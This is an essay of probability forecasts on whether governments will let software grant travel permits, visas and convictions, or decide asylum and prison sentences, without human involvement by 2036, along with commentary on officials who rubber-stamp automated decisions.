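The percentages below are judgements about what will happen by the end of 2036, assuming that AI continues to improve quickly. "No human" means that nobody is meaningfully involved in the individual case.

| Event | Chance | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software grants most travel permits in Britain, Canada and the EU with no human | 90% | ETIAS opens and clears most travellers within minutes | A serious attack by someone with an automated permit |
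| Canada lets software give final approval to some ordinary visitor visas | 60% | The department automates admissibility checks for these visas | Audits find many mistaken approvals |
| England and Wales convict people online with no magistrate | 70% | Ministers make the missing regulations | Ministers abandon the scheme, or many convictions turn out to be wrong |
| An established democracy lets software refuse asylum or order removals with no human | 10% | A law makes refusal automatic for listed countries or routes and limits appeals | A top court recognises a right to a human decision in these cases |
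| An established democracy lets software impose prison sentences with no human | 2% | A legislature allows it with the defendant's consent | Constitutional courts rule that a judge must be human |

Automatic permit approvals get the highest figure because they are already common and the people affected rarely complain. The remaining doubt is mostly about Europe, which has delayed ETIAS several times. Visitor visas are less certain because mistaken approvals are embarrassing and the Canadian department has promised to keep officers in charge of final decisions.

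Parliament approved the online conviction scheme years ago, and it would save magistrates' time, but ministers still haven't started it, which suggests that they are in no hurry. If they do start it, the most informative figures will be how many people plead guilty and how many later ask a court to cancel the conviction. Few complaints would encourage ministers to add offences to the scheme, even though people like Joe might not know that they had grounds to complain.

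The estimated likelihood is lower for prison sentences than for asylum and removal decisions because the obstacles are greater. A government would have to overcome constitutional rules, the legal profession and the public's expectation that a judge will decide, and it would save very little by no longer having a judge sign each sentence. In many countries, people facing removal have weaker rights to a hearing than criminal defendants do, and voters often want removals to happen faster. An authoritarian government could automate prison sentences by decree, but it might prefer judges whom it can instruct in sensitive cases. China's highest court forbids software from deciding cases.

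Governments are much more likely to have officials approve automated decisions with little review than to openly delegate the decisions to software. There is perhaps a 40% chance that by 2036 a court or regulator in an established democracy will find that officials who signed asylum refusals or removal orders had no meaningful involvement in those decisions. The practice itself is more likely than such a finding, because proving it requires records that the authorities hold.

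The earliest signs would be administrative changes. A ministry might raise the number of cases each official must finish, stop requiring officials to read the full interview transcript, or ask for written reasons only when they disagree with the software. None of these needs a vote in parliament, and a ministry could adopt all of them and still truthfully say that a human makes every decision.
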